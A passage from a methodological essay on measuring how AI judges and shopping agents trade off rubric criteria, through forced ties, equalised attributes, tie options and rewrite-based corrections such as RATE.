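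With three criteria and no ties at the start, either one answer in a pair leads on all three or the criteria split two to one. In a two-to-one split, tying either of the two criteria that favour the same answer leaves the other two in conflict, so any stable winner is informative. Tying the third leaves two criteria that favour the same answer, so the winner doesn't show which one decided the verdict. The tester therefore needs at least two sets of pairs, because no single pair can cover all three ties.

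Longer rubrics make the condition harder to meet. If one of five criteria is tied, four remain, and an answer that leads on only one of them has to beat an answer that is at least as good on the other three. The judges that Pan and colleagues tested would rarely choose such an answer, since they tended to pick the one that led on more criteria. A tester with a long rubric will usually have to tie several criteria at once and leave only two in conflict.

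### Tying every listed criterion

Suppose both answers to the boiling-water question are correct, equally clear and equally well sourced, but worded differently, so the rubric gives no reason to prefer either. If the same position wins in both orders, position is the likely cause. If the same answer wins in both orders, either something outside the rubric favours it or the judge rates the answers unequal on a listed criterion. Having the judge compare the answers on each criterion separately helps to rule out the second explanation.

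Pairs of identical texts usefully complement this control, because only position or random variation can produce a winner. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) includes such pairs in TraceJudgeBench, a benchmark that measures how citations affect judges. The benchmark also has pairs with the same substantive content in which one answer has source labels or blocks of displayed evidence. When simply told to choose the better answer, GPT-5.5 picked the one with citations in 85.8% of comparisons based on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash in 47.2%.

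The answers that judges consistently prefer in a full tie may share several features, so further tests are needed to identify which feature decides the verdict. Zhao and colleagues made six versions of the cited answers to separate these features, including one with only the source names, one with only the evidence text and one with added length. The full citations and the source names alone had the strongest effects, and length did not account for the whole preference. The judges seem to have responded to the appearance of an authoritative source.

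Length still needs a separate check. In the summary experiment by Zarei and colleagues, the longer summary won about 74% of decided comparisons. When the researchers held all summaries to a length budget, that figure fell to about 57%, and the average gap between winner and loser shrank from 13 or 14 words to about one. Adding a sentence to make two answers tie on correctness could easily create a larger gap.

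### Reading a table of results

Suppose a tester runs the procedure with 100 pairs for each tie, chosen so that the other two criteria always favour different answers. The judge may declare a tie. These counts are invented:

| Tied criterion | Resolved by correctness | Resolved by clarity | Resolved by evidence | Tie in both orders | Result varied with order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | – | 58 | 14 | 10 | 18 |
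| Clarity | 77 | – | 9 | 4 | 10 |
| Evidence | 70 | 12 | – | 6 | 12 |

The tester also runs 100 pairs with all three criteria tied. The judge declares a tie in both orders for 71 pairs, its verdict changes with the order for 17, and it picks the same answer in both orders for 12. In 11 of those 12, it picks the longer answer.

In the first row, where correctness is equal, clarity decides 58 pairs and evidence decides 14, while the other 28 have no identified resolving criterion. In the other two rows, correctness usually prevails when it conflicts with clarity or evidence. The simplest description is that this judge puts correctness first, clarity second and evidence third, although a weighted sum with unequal weights could produce the same table.

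In the full-tie control, where the answers tied on every rubric criterion, the judge still had a stable preference in 12 of 100 pairs. The counts of 9, 12 and 14 are about that size, so they are weak evidence that the criteria in those columns decided any verdicts. A preference for longer answers might account for most of them, but it couldn't plausibly account for the counts of 58, 70 and 77. The comparison is rough, because an unlisted cue such as length may have less influence when the answers differ on a listed criterion.

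Like flip rates, these counts depend on how much the answers differed, so a tester should publish the sizes of the differences next to the table.

How the tester treats ties can also change the main figure. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) compares three methods for human votes: dropping ties, counting each as half a vote for each side, and counting them all against one side. In the first row of our table, among pairs with a stable winner or a stable tie, clarity's share would be 81% with ties dropped, 77% with ties split and 71% with ties counted against it. Reporting ties in their own column avoids having to choose between these methods.

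### Should the judge be allowed to answer "tie"?

If the judge has to name a winner, its verdicts can't show how often it saw no difference. Suppose it picks A in 60% of forced choices. It may prefer A in 60% of cases and B in the rest, or it may prefer A in 20%, see no difference in the other 80%, and pick A in half of those. Zhang and colleagues prove that records of forced choices cannot distinguish such possibilities. Their argument is about human labels, but it applies equally to an AI judge.

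Allowing ties can also make verdicts more stable. Zarei and colleagues gave judges an "Equal" option and a prompt that made them consider each criterion before choosing. Together, these changes reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44 to 65% across the eight pairings of judge and layout. Their measure counts a tie in only one order as a disagreement, so a judge could not lower its disagreement rate just by replacing one of two conflicting choices with a tie. It could do so by declaring a tie in both orders, but that result is itself useful for a forced-tie test.

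Scoring each answer separately and comparing the scores is a poor substitute for a tie option. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, GPT-5 was the judge and used only about 20 different values on a scale from 0 to 100. Its separate scores were equal for 59.8% of 7,000 pairs, but when it saw both answers together, it declared a tie only 3.9% of the time.

Many of the differences the judge found in direct comparison were real. In 3,662 pairs, the separate scores were equal but the reference labels favoured one answer. The judge named a winner in 97.9% of these and was right 78.5% of the time, with accuracy rising from 66.3% for the smallest differences to 94.1% for the largest. So two edited answers that both score 80 for correctness may still differ in correctness by an amount the judge would notice side by side, which is why step 3 includes a direct comparison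 on the tied criterion.

Direct comparison can also produce a winner when the answers barely differ. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that two smaller judges gave competing answers average scores only 0.19 and 0.36 points apart on a 10-point scale, and neither gap was statistically significant. The judges still named winners when they saw the answers together, and on many questions with almost no difference in score, the winner changed between runs. The two studies are compatible, because the other one had reference labels showing that many of its tied pairs really did differ. A tester without such labels can at least check whether the same answer keeps winning when the order is swapped and the comparison is repeated.

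The wording of the tie option matters as much as its presence. Zhao and colleagues tried five prompts, from a plain request for a preference to a strict one that required a tie unless the answers differed in substance. The stricter prompts stopped judges from rewarding citations, and the judges still chose the correct answer over the incorrect one at least 93% of the time. But some of these prompts also led judges to declare ties between answers that differed in quality, including in a set of 100 pairs where both answers reached the right conclusion but one left out or weakened a step in its supporting argument. Two human annotators agreed that the more complete answer was better in 91 of those pairs.

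If the prompt tells the judge to decide on correctness and otherwise call a tie, the judge will call a tie whenever an edit succeeds in making the two answers equally correct. The tester might then conclude that clarity and evidence don't influence the judge, when the prompt had forbidden it to use them. The prompt should instead let the judge call a tie if neither answer is better overall. The tester can check whether the judge calls ties too freely by including a few pairs with known, moderate differences on the remaining criteria.

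"Tie" can also mean two things after an edit: that the judge finds no remaining differences, or that it finds differences in both directions and can't determine which matters more. The second is likely to be common, since the frontier model that Pan and colleagues tested named a winner in only 5% of conflicts where each answer was better on one criterion. Offering "equal" and "better in different ways" as separate options would distinguish the two. The tester can then rerun the undecided pairs with a forced choice. A stable winner in that run suggests a weak priority, and the tester should record it separately from the choices the judge made when it was free to decline.

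### Equal options in human decision research

Psychologists studied forced choices between equal options long before AI judges existed. *Consistency of Choice Between Equally-Valued Alternatives* (Slovic, 1974; journal version 1975) asked whether people choose at random between two options they value equally. In the first experiment, 41 students saw two baseball players described by batting average and home runs, with one of the four numbers missing. Each student filled in the number that would make the players equally valuable. Three weeks later, and again a week after that, the students ranked the players they had equated.

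Of the 41 students, 22 put the player with the better batting average first both times, compared with about 10 expected if they had chosen at random. Only 6 put the home-run hitter first both times. A second experiment used ten kinds of choice, including job applicants, car tires and routes to work. On average, 78% of people chose the option that was better on the dimension they considered more important, and 80% made the same choice a week later.

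One objection is that the students may have made errors when they equated the options. In a third experiment, Slovic had smokers draw curves through combinations of cigarettes and money that they valued equally, and then choose between points on the same curve. Of the nine whose curves were usable, five consistently favoured more money, one favoured more cigarettes and two showed no consistent preference. In a fourth experiment, Slovic told 11 people that one typist's advantage in quality exactly offset another's advantage in speed, and ten chose the typist with the advantage in quality.

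Slovic's design resembles a forced tie, but it sets the total margin M to zero and leaves the differences on both dimensions in place. A forced tie sets only one difference, d_j, to zero and lets M take whatever value results. Slovic's design therefore shows which dimension gains influence when people have to choose, while a forced tie shows which option the remaining criteria favor. With only two dimensions, a forced tie would be trivial because the option that led on the other dimension would be better outright.

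The pattern Slovic found became known as the prominence effect. In *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (2012, a reprint of a 1988 article), Tversky, Sattath and Slovic developed it into a broader account of how weights change with the task. *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* (1999) proposes that the most prominent attribute gets more weight when the task is to tell options apart than when it is to make them equal.

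An AI judge might similarly give two answers the same overall score and then favour the more correct one when asked to choose. This could explain why a judge picks winners among answers with equal scores, as could the coarse scale that the GPT-5 judge used. A tester could check whether those winners tend to lead on the criterion that the rubric presents as most important. Until someone does, it is safer to confirm a tie in the same side-by-side format that produces the verdict.

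The even swaps method comes closer to making two options equal on a single criterion. Hammond, Keeney and Raiffa introduced it in *Even swaps* as a way to make trade-offs between objectives that have no common scale. In the hiring example from Bhattacharjya and Kephart, the manager wants to compare Alice with Chris, who is ahead on technical skills. She imagines raising Alice's score from 3 to 4 to match Chris's, and decides she would give up one year of Alice's experience in return. The imaginary Alice, whom she values as much as the real one, has five years of experience and is at least as good as Chris on every criterion, so the manager hires Alice.

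The manager's swap keeps Alice's overall value the same, because the lost year offsets the gain in skills. A forced tie leaves out this compensation so that the tester can see what happens when the advantage disappears. If a tester raised B's correctness and made B less clear to compensate, the judge's verdict should stay the same, and the tester would learn nothing about which criterion comes next. An even swap could still help measure how much clarity a judge will trade for a given gain in correctness, which a forced tie can't measure.

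Under take-the-best, the lexicographic rule described earlier, a tie on one criterion leaves the decision to the next. If a judge followed this rule, a tester could recover its whole ranking by using pairs in which the remaining criteria conflict. Tying the pairs on correctness would show which criterion comes second, and tying them on that criterion as well would show which comes third.

Amos Tversky's model of elimination by aspects, which Slovic describes, adds an element of chance. A car buyer picks one feature at random, with important features more likely to come up, and rejects every car that lacks it. The buyer repeats this with other features until one car is left. A feature that all the cars share eliminates none of them, so it has no effect on the choice. But because the order is random, the same buyer facing the same cars could decide on price one day and on the transmission the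 next. If an AI judge works like this, a tied pair has no fixed resolving criterion. Clarity would settle the choice in some runs and evidence in others, and the useful result would be how often each did.

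## What experiments with equalised attributes have found

Several published experiments come close to a forced tie, though most ask a model to choose between drugs, policies or products rather than written answers. Each option is a short list of attributes, so an experimenter can make two options equal on one attribute by changing a word or a number.

### Equalising one attribute in a table

Freedman and Toni asked models to choose between two options, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. Each option was better than the other on at least one attribute, so every choice involved a trade-off. In the drugs version, the attributes were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and the model had to pick the drug that would do most for patients over five years. Two other versions used public policies and software. The model also had to name the attribute that mattered most.

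For each model and version, the researchers fitted a logistic equation, of the form Cao and colleagues used for judges, to choices on 400 problems. Each attribute's contribution to the log-odds of choosing A is its fitted weight multiplied by the difference between A's level and B's (A minus B), with low counted as −1, medium as 0 and high as 1. The researchers inferred that the driver of a choice was the attribute that contributed most to the winning side.

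Suppose drug A leads by two levels on efficacy, while B leads by two on safety and one on durability. With invented weights of 1.2, 0.7 and 0.4 per level, the contributions are +2.4, −1.4 and −0.4, which sum to +0.6. The model therefore picks A about 65% of the time, and efficacy is inferred to be the deciding criterion. If both drugs had medium efficacy, the sum would be −1.8 and the model would pick A about 14% of the time.

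The fitted equations predicted 80.4% of choices on 100 new problems, averaged over three versions and eight model settings. Giving every attribute the same weight predicted 69.2%, and picking the option that led on more attributes predicted 63.4%. A more flexible method, which could give each combination of differences its own probability, predicted 80.6%, so there is little sign that the attributes interacted.

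The attribute that the model named matched the inferred driver in 61.0% of cases. Some of the mismatches came from cases where the two largest contributions to the chosen side were close in size. The named and inferred drivers differed in 42.0% of the quarter of cases with the smallest gaps between those contributions, but in only 11.0% of the quarter with the largest gaps.

The researchers then intervened on each attribute in turn, in three combinations of model and version. "Equalise" set the attribute to medium for both options, and "drop" removed it. In 314 cases, the named attribute differed from the inferred driver, so the two could be compared directly:

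| Intervention | Choices changed by removing the inferred driver's advantage | Choices changed by removing the named attribute's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Equalise | 187 (59.6%) | 96 (30.6%) |
| Drop | 186 (59.2%) | 113 (36.0%) |

Equalising the inferred driver had about twice the effect of equalising the named attribute. The margin inequality predicts roughly this, since the inferred driver is by definition the largest contributor to the chosen side. The edited pairs weren't used to fit the equation, so the result is good evidence that the fitted weights describe something real. The inferred driver didn't decide every case, though, since the model made the same choice in about 40% of them after the driver was equalised.

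Some of the flips would have happened without an edit. Pairs of answers to the same problem, including versions with the options or attributes reordered, picked the same option only 73.3% of the time. This instability can't easily explain the gap between 59.6% and 30.6%, since both figures come from the same cases, but each figure alone probably overstates the edit's effect.

### A flip without a resolving attribute

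Freedman and Toni recorded whether the choice changed and whether the named attribute changed. They did not directly record which remaining attribute resolved the tie. In the drug example, B leads on both safety and durability once efficacy is equal, so we can't tell from its win which attribute resolved the tie.

The attribute that the model names after the edit is a poor substitute for the inferred driver, because the two often differed before any edit. The named attribute also changed more often than the choice. When the researchers equalised reliability in the software version, one model changed its choice in 38.0% of cases and its named attribute in 56.2%. Some changes in the named attribute are reasonable, because a tied attribute is no longer a good reason for choosing either option.

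A reanalysis could identify the resolving attribute for some pairs. Suppose efficacy favours A, and each of the other three attributes is equally likely to favour A, favour B or be tied. Among pairs that involve a trade-off, B leads on exactly one of the three in 12 out of 19, or about 63%. Under the assumptions in the previous section, if B wins such a pair in both orders after efficacy is tied, the attribute it leads on must have decided the verdict. The share would be lower among actual flips, since B is more likely to win when it leads on several attributes.

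In response to a separate prompt, models in the study also rated how decisive each attribute difference was, from 0 (no impact) to 1 (fully decisive). Three model settings almost always gave 0 to attributes on which the options were tied. Three others gave a positive score to 87 to 89% of these attributes, averaging about 0.3, compared with 0.6 for attributes that differed. A tester who checks for a tie by asking an AI judge how much correctness mattered may therefore get a positive score even when the two answers are equally correct. The direct comparison in step 3 of the procedure avoids this problem.

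### Matching ratings, then prices

Shopping experiments have equalised attributes one after another. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, built ABxLab, software that alters a web page before an AI agent sees it. The agent had two product pages open and had to put the better product in its cart. They tested 17 models in over 80,000 trials, varying which product the agent saw first and adding a "nudge", such as "This product is a best seller!", to one of the products.

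The main experiment had three conditions, each with 50 pairs of products. In the first, the original pairs could differ by up to 10 points in customer rating, on a 100-point scale, and by up to 50% in price. In the second, the products in each pair had the same rating. For the third, the researchers edited the pairs from the second condition so that their prices were equal too.

The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to a product's chance of being chosen, for seven of the models. Where a cell has three numbers, they are for the original pairs, the pairs with matched ratings, and the pairs with matched ratings and prices. In the last condition, "cheaper" means the product that had cost less before the edit.

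| Model | Higher rated | Cheaper | Nudged | Seen first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 24.5 / 75.5 / −9.0 | 13.4 / 21.7 / 53.3 | 16.7 / −2.1 / −5.1 |
| o3 | 77.6 | 15.2 / 83.3 / −11.7 | 7.7 / 18.7 / 48.4 | 13.4 / −1.2 / −4.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.8 | 33.8 / 75.1 / −3.6 | 31.2 / 36.8 / 55.8 | −2.0 / −10.5 / −47.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.7 | 30.2 / 93.2 / −4.6 | 1.4 / 2.4 / 9.7 | 5.2 / −2.2 / −12.8 |
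| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 32.5 / 20.4 / −10.2 | 37.2 / 43.8 / 55.9 | −9.2 / −38.3 / −23.5 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 65.6 | 6.4 / −6.4 / −6.3 | 23.9 / 44.4 / 41.5 | −2.0 / −19.4 / −34.9 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 2.9 | −0.9 / 1.3 / −0.3 | 0.5 / −2.0 / 0.0 | 88.8 / 92.0 / 92.7 |

Across all 17 models, the median effect of a lower price rose from 24.2 points in the original pairs to 53.1 with matched ratings. The median effect of a nudge rose from 8.8 to 20.7 with matched ratings, and to 38.5 when prices were matched too. Order had a statistically significant effect on four models in the original pairs and on 13 in each matched condition, usually favouring the product seen second.

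Cherep and colleagues infer that agents use "hierarchical decision rules". On this account, an agent looks first at ratings, turns to price if the ratings are equal, and responds most to nudges when neither separates the products. This resembles the take-the-best heuristic.

### Why the evidence for a hierarchy is weaker than it looks

To equalise the ratings in the first step of the comparison, the researchers selected new product pairs, with a different mix of categories, rather than editing the ratings of the original pairs. The jump in the price effect could therefore come partly from the new products.

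The selection rules suggest one way this could happen. Each original pair consisted of neighbours in a list of products sorted by price, while the products in a matched pair could be up to ten places apart, so their price gaps may have been larger. A separate ABxLab experiment found that once a product was clearly cheaper, further reductions made little difference. But a shift from trivial gaps to noticeable ones would still increase the effect of price.

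The second step is a much better controlled comparison, because price matching edited the same pairs to force a tie on price. The effect of nudges rose in 16 of the 17 models, so price differences had been limiting it. The products that had been cheaper also lost their advantage, which suggests that the agents had been responding to the price itself and not to something else about those products.

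Even so, a weighted sum would produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent adds 3 to a product's log-odds for being cheaper and 1 for having a nudge. When prices differ, it picks the nudged product 98% of the time if that product is cheaper and 12% if it is more expensive. That averages 55%, against 45% for the product without the nudge, a gap of 10 percentage points. When prices are equal, the agent picks the nudged product 73% of the time and the other 27%, a gap of 46 points. The weights are the same in both cases, but the nudge has more effect when prices are equal because there is no large price advantage to overcome.

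Under a strict hierarchy, but not a weighted sum, a nudge should have no effect while prices differ. When only ratings were matched, the nudge effect was 2.4 points for Llama 4 Maverick, which is close to a strict hierarchy, and 36.8 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Gemini result looks more like a trade-off, unless the model treated many of the price differences as too small to matter.

The proposed order doesn't fit every model either. With ratings matched, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini responded more to nudges than to price, and GPT-4.1 Nano chose almost entirely by position in all three conditions. Cherep and colleagues also looked for the hierarchy in the agents' written reasoning, using GPT-4o to classify the factors mentioned. They found the full sequence hard to see, but the factors the agents mentioned were broadly those that affected their choices.

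Randomising attributes on the same products avoids the selection problem, which gives cleaner estimates of each attribute's effect. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) did this in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, using ACES, a mock online shop that shows eight products at a time. In each of 500 scenarios per product category, they shuffled the positions, assigned tags such as "Sponsored" at random, and varied each product's price, rating and number of reviews. But their statistical model adds up the attributes' effects, so a good fit would not rule out a hierarchy.

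ACES also tested products that differed on only one attribute, where any sensible rule should pick the better product. The models sometimes failed to do so when the difference was small. When one product's rating was 0.1 stars higher, Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose it, while GPT-4o chose another in 71.7% of trials. GPT-4.1 failed to choose a slightly cheaper product about 9% of the time. Larger differences reduced the errors. If an AI judge shows no preference when only one criterion differs, a tester should try a larger difference before concluding that the judge ignores that criterion.

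### Measuring the trade-off directly

A forced tie doesn't measure how large a disadvantage a cue could overcome. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) measured this by raising the price of the product with the cue until models chose it only half the time.

The experiment started with pairs of products, either headphones or coffee machines, that had the same price, rating and specifications. It added one sentence, the cue, to one product's description, then raised that product's price in steps, up to 26%. The cue's price-equivalent is the smallest price premium at which the model picks the product with the cue in no more than half of trials. Each product carried the cue and appeared first equally often. The full audit covered 113,472 trials and seven models.

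With GPT-4o and headphones, the results were:

| Sentence added | Chosen at equal price | Price-equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | 100% | 12.9% |
| "Recommended by audio experts." | 100% | 19.8% |
| A note that each unit has a printed serial number | 99% | 2.0% |
| "Only a few left in stock." | 95% | 1.6% |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it," against "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" on the other product | 72% | 22.3% |

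At equal prices, the best-seller claim and the serial number appear to have the same influence, but the claim is worth about $17 on a $130 pair of headphones and the serial number less than $3. The last two rows reverse in rank, because the model chose the scarce product more often at equal prices but stopped choosing it after a tiny price increase. Ranking criteria by how often each one settles a tie could mislead in the same way.

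Raising the best-seller's price also helps show whether a judge follows a weighted sum or a lexicographic rule, a question that a forced tie left open. Under a lexicographic rule, the judge would either choose the best-seller at any premium or reject it at the first price increase, depending on whether the claim or price ranked higher. GPT-4o kept choosing the best-seller until the premium reached about 13%, and then switched. It did respond to small price differences when neither product had a cue, choosing the more expensive of two otherwise identical products only 2% of the time at a 2% premium. For this cue, then, the model seems to have been trading the claim off against price.

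However, the cues seem to have made the model less sensitive to price, whereas a simple weighted sum with fixed weights would keep that sensitivity constant. In the fitted curves, each extra percentage point of price lowered the log-odds of choosing the more expensive product by about 1.1 with no cue, 0.3 with the best-seller claim and 0.1 with the "keep it" wording. Part of this drop in sensitivity may come from averaging over six pairs with different switching points, which ranged from 10.0% to more than 26% for the best-seller claim.

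A price-equivalent also depends on how much the model cares about price. In the simplest case, where the log-odds of choosing the product with the cue are δ − λg, the switching point is

g* = δ/λ,

so a high value can mean a strong cue (large δ) or a weak response to price (small λ). Amazon's Nova Micro kept choosing the best-seller at more than double the price. But it also chose the dearer of two identical products 44% of the time at a 10% premium, so its result may say little about the strength of the claim.

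An even split does not necessarily mean indifference either, because in a balanced design a model that always chose the first product would pick the one with the cue exactly half the time. For the scarcity claim, GPT-4o's switching point was 6.1% when the scarce product came first and 0.9% when it came second. Buecheler and colleagues apply the same warning to AI judges.

A tester could adapt the method to a judge by replacing price with a criterion that comes in steps. For example, they might write two answers that each contain ten facts, make A clearer than B, and introduce errors into A one at a time until the judge prefers it only half the time. If a single minor error were always enough, correctness would take precedence over clarity, at least for differences of this size. If it took three errors, A's advantage in clarity would offset roughly three errors. Unlike dollars, errors vary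 in seriousness, so the result would depend on which facts the tester changed and in what order.

Any such exchange rate may also depend on the rest of the prompt. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) ran 140,000 trials in which 12 models chose between a standard product and a better, more expensive one. Doubling the better product's relative price lowered the chance of choosing it by 15 percentage points on average, and doubling its relative quality score raised the chance by 44 points. Both responses were gradual rather than all-or-nothing. But presenting the purchase as a treat or an upgrade, instead of a routine replacement, more than doubled the average model's rate of choosing the better product. The theory of human choice being tested predicts that this framing makes people care more about quality and less about price, but it didn't reliably have that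 effect on the models.

### How far the results carry over to judges of prose

The methods of these experiments carry over to judges that read ordinary text better than the numerical results do. A weighted sum predicts such judges' verdicts about as well as it predicts choices from tables. Cao and colleagues reached an accuracy of about 82% on text with 87 qualities, and Freedman and Toni reached 80.4% on tables with four. Freedman and Toni set the level of each attribute themselves, whereas Cao and colleagues had to ask each judge which answer had more of each quality, so the predictions for text depend on the judge's own assessment of the answers.

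Those readings vary most on factual accuracy, which is what a tie on correctness has to equalise. When two judges in the study chose different winners, they agreed 91.5% of the time on which answer was more harmful, but only 64.2% on which was more factually accurate. An edit that makes two answers equally accurate to one judge may therefore leave one answer seeming more accurate to another judge.

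Other raters' scores can be a poor guide to a person's preferences. Pan and colleagues used the strict Pareto rule to predict people's overall preferences from scores on individual criteria. Across 2,707 comparisons, the rule predicted the opposite of a person's actual preference 0.6% of the time when it used that person's own scores and 28.8% of the time when it used the average scores of other raters.

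Turning a table into prose can also change the verdict by itself. When the criteria conflicted, all six open-weight models that Pan and colleagues tested named winners more often from text than from exact comparisons. The models also misread pairs with a clear winner. Even a modest change of format can matter. Buecheler and colleagues tested Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option instead of text, and found that the price-equivalent of the best-seller claim rose from 2.0% to 10.8% when they supplied the product details as structured data rather than in a written prompt.

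The experiment by Sun and colleagues falls between tables and prose, because quality appeared only in written descriptions. One model wrote five descriptions of each product, matched to within five words in length, and another scored them for quality. The tested models' choices followed those scores, which suggests that models make graded trade-offs outside tables too.

The order of cues in the shopping experiments probably isn't evidence of how a judge ranks correctness, clarity and evidence. The shopping agents had no rubric, only an instruction to find the best product, and one sentence about the user could reorder their priorities. When Cherep and colleagues told agents that the user didn't trust expert recommendations, those recommendations had almost no effect, but they decided almost every choice when the agents were told that the user valued them highly. A rubric might change a judge's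 priorities just as much.

The effect of position seems more likely to carry over. It grew when ABxLab's products became more alike, and it was large when Zarei and colleagues asked judges to compare summaries. In ACES, it persisted when agents received a plain list of product data instead of a web page, and when the prompt told them to ignore position. Its direction is less dependable. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favouring the bottom row of products to the top. Measuring a judge's position bias on an earlier version therefore can't replace running both orders on the current one.

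The largest difference is that changing a price from $38.99 to $35.99 leaves the rest of a product page intact, while correcting the physics in answer B can also change its length, clarity or detail.

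## Changing one property of a text while keeping its content

Editing one property of a text tends to change others, because the same words determine its clarity, facts, length and tone. An editor who makes an answer clearer may, for example, cut a phrase that a judge would have credited as evidence.

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, call every such edit a compound treatment, a term from causal inference for an intervention that bundles the intended change with others. B can be written clearly in many ways, so two careful editors could get different verdicts from the same judge. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, likewise found that simply comparing texts with and without a feature gives badly biased estimates of its effect, because the feature is mixed with the text's other information.

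### Three ways to build the texts

The most controlled method leaves the answer untouched and changes only a label on it, such as its author, date or source. Zhao and colleagues came close to this in one version of their citation tests, where they added a source name to an answer. Because the answer's wording stays the same, its length, clarity and correctness can't differ between versions. But a label can't make a wrong answer right, so this method can't produce a tie on correctness or clarity. A label may also imply several things at once. For example, "checked by a physicist" suggests both expertise and a second reader.

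A tester can instead start from a list of requirements and generate texts that meet some and fail others. Pan and colleagues built TradeoffBench this way and used a program to confirm which requirements each text met and which it failed. The tester then knows how each text does on every listed requirement, but programs can check only simple requirements, such as a word limit.

For less mechanical criteria, *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model as the checker. The first model is given an answer that either meets or fails a criterion, and writes another answer to the same question that should do the opposite. An auditor model then compares the two answers in both orders. If either verdict is wrong, the first model tries again, and the procedure drops the item after a fixed number of failures.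 The paper uses these pairs to train small judges, but a tester could build forced ties in a similar way. The auditor confirms that the criterion has changed, but not that everything else has stayed the same.

Separately written answers often differ in form, and a judge might respond to that difference. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six surface features of an answer, such as its length and number of negations, without showing it the question. On HaluEval QA, a benchmark of accurate and hallucinated answers, the classifier would correctly rank a random pair of one accurate and one hallucinated answer about 97% of the time. The hallucinated answers averaged 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3, so a judge could do well on this benchmark just by preferring short answers. Testers can train the same kind of classifier on their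 own edited and unedited texts. If the classifier can distinguish them, the judge may be able to as well.

The third method is to ask a language model to change only one property of a finished text. This works on real answers and for almost any property that an instruction can describe, but researchers don't fully control what else the model changes. *VoirDire* (Shin and Sala, 2026) limits these other changes by specifying the property to change, the part of the text to edit, a rule for editing it and a list of things to preserve. For example, the instruction for concision is to remove redundancy while keeping the original claims, sentiment and numbers. A program checks each result, and the researchers discard pairs that fail.

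| Method | What it can isolate | What it can't isolate |
|---|---|---|
| Change a label | The judge's response to the label | The judge's response to the answer's own qualities |
| Generate texts from requirements | One listed criterion, if the texts match on all the others | Unlisted features, such as phrasing |
| Rewrite with a model | The average effect of a property in real texts, after a correction for side effects | The effect of the property in any single pair |

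This order reflects how much the tester knows about the differences, not how many there are. A light rewrite may share far more wording with its original than two generated answers share with each other.

### Rewriting twice

The best-known correction for a rewrite's side effects comes from Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*. They studied reward models, which are judges that score a single answer, usually so that developers can train another model on the scores. To measure how much a score depends on a property such as positive sentiment, they asked GPT-4o to reverse that property and "change *nothing* else". GPT-4o corrected typos anyway, so comparing the original with the rewrite would measure the effect of the typos as well as the sentiment.

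RATE, short for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators, compares two rewritten texts instead:

1. Label each answer according to whether it has the property.
2. Have a model rewrite the answer to reverse the property.
3. Have the same model rewrite the result to restore the property.
4. Score both rewrites, subtract the score of the one without the property from the score of the one with it, and average over all answers.

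Let R(y) be the score of answer y, let W be 1 if the answer has the property and 0 if it doesn't, and let Re(y, w) be a rewrite of y that sets W to w. The difference for one answer is

δ = R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)) if the original has the property, and
δ = R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) if it doesn't.

Neither line includes the original text's score. The rewriter produced both texts being compared, so if it always corrects typos, neither text has any.

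Reber and colleagues tested the method on a property that should have no effect: whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. Here are the scores for two of the reviews, with typos in 30% of the first one's words:

| Review | Original | Rewrite | Rewrite of the rewrite | Effect of a vowel, one rewrite | Effect of a vowel, two rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
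| Starts with a vowel, has typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| Starts with a consonant, no typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 |

With one rewrite, starting with a vowel appears to lower the score by an average of 1 point. With two rewrites, the apparent reduction is only 0.05 points. In the full experiment, the one-rewrite estimate became more negative as the researchers added typos, while RATE's two-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

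The rewriter sometimes changed the content too. In the second review, "my girlfriend" became "an ex-girlfriend", and the second rewrite kept that change. In another case, the original answer was a request to clarify what "task rabbit" meant. When asked to make it more positive, GPT-4o instead explained what Task Rabbit was. The score rose from 0.077 to 0.108, then fell to 0.094 when GPT-4o made the explanation less positive. Comparing only the original with the first rewrite would put the effect of sentiment at 0.031, but more than half of that increase came from answering the question.

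With this correction, RATE found much smaller effects of length in several leading reward models than a plain comparison of long and short answers did. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known bias toward long answers may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons.

### When the side effects don't cancel

RATE assumes that the side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. It also assumes that they add to the score without interacting with the property. If m₁ is the average contribution of side effects when the rewriter adds the property, and m₀ is their average contribution when it removes the property, then

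average δ = true effect + (m₁ − m₀).

The last term disappears only if the two averages are equal. This is plausible for typos, which a rewriter will probably correct in either direction, but much less plausible for clarity. Suppose the rewriter produces about 60 words when it makes an answer clear and about 40 when it makes one muddled. Every comparison then includes a 20-word difference. If the judge gives 0.01 points per extra word, the estimated effect of clarity will be 0.2 points too high, and a third or fourth rewrite won't correct this.

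Some evidence suggests that direct rewrites are better at adding a property than at removing one. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), GPT-5-mini rated their quality at 9.38 out of 10 when they added a property and 7.97 when they removed one, while GPT-4.1-mini gave scores of 9.44 and 8.43. These ratings don't measure side effects separately, but they give a reason to doubt that adding and removing a property have the same side effects.

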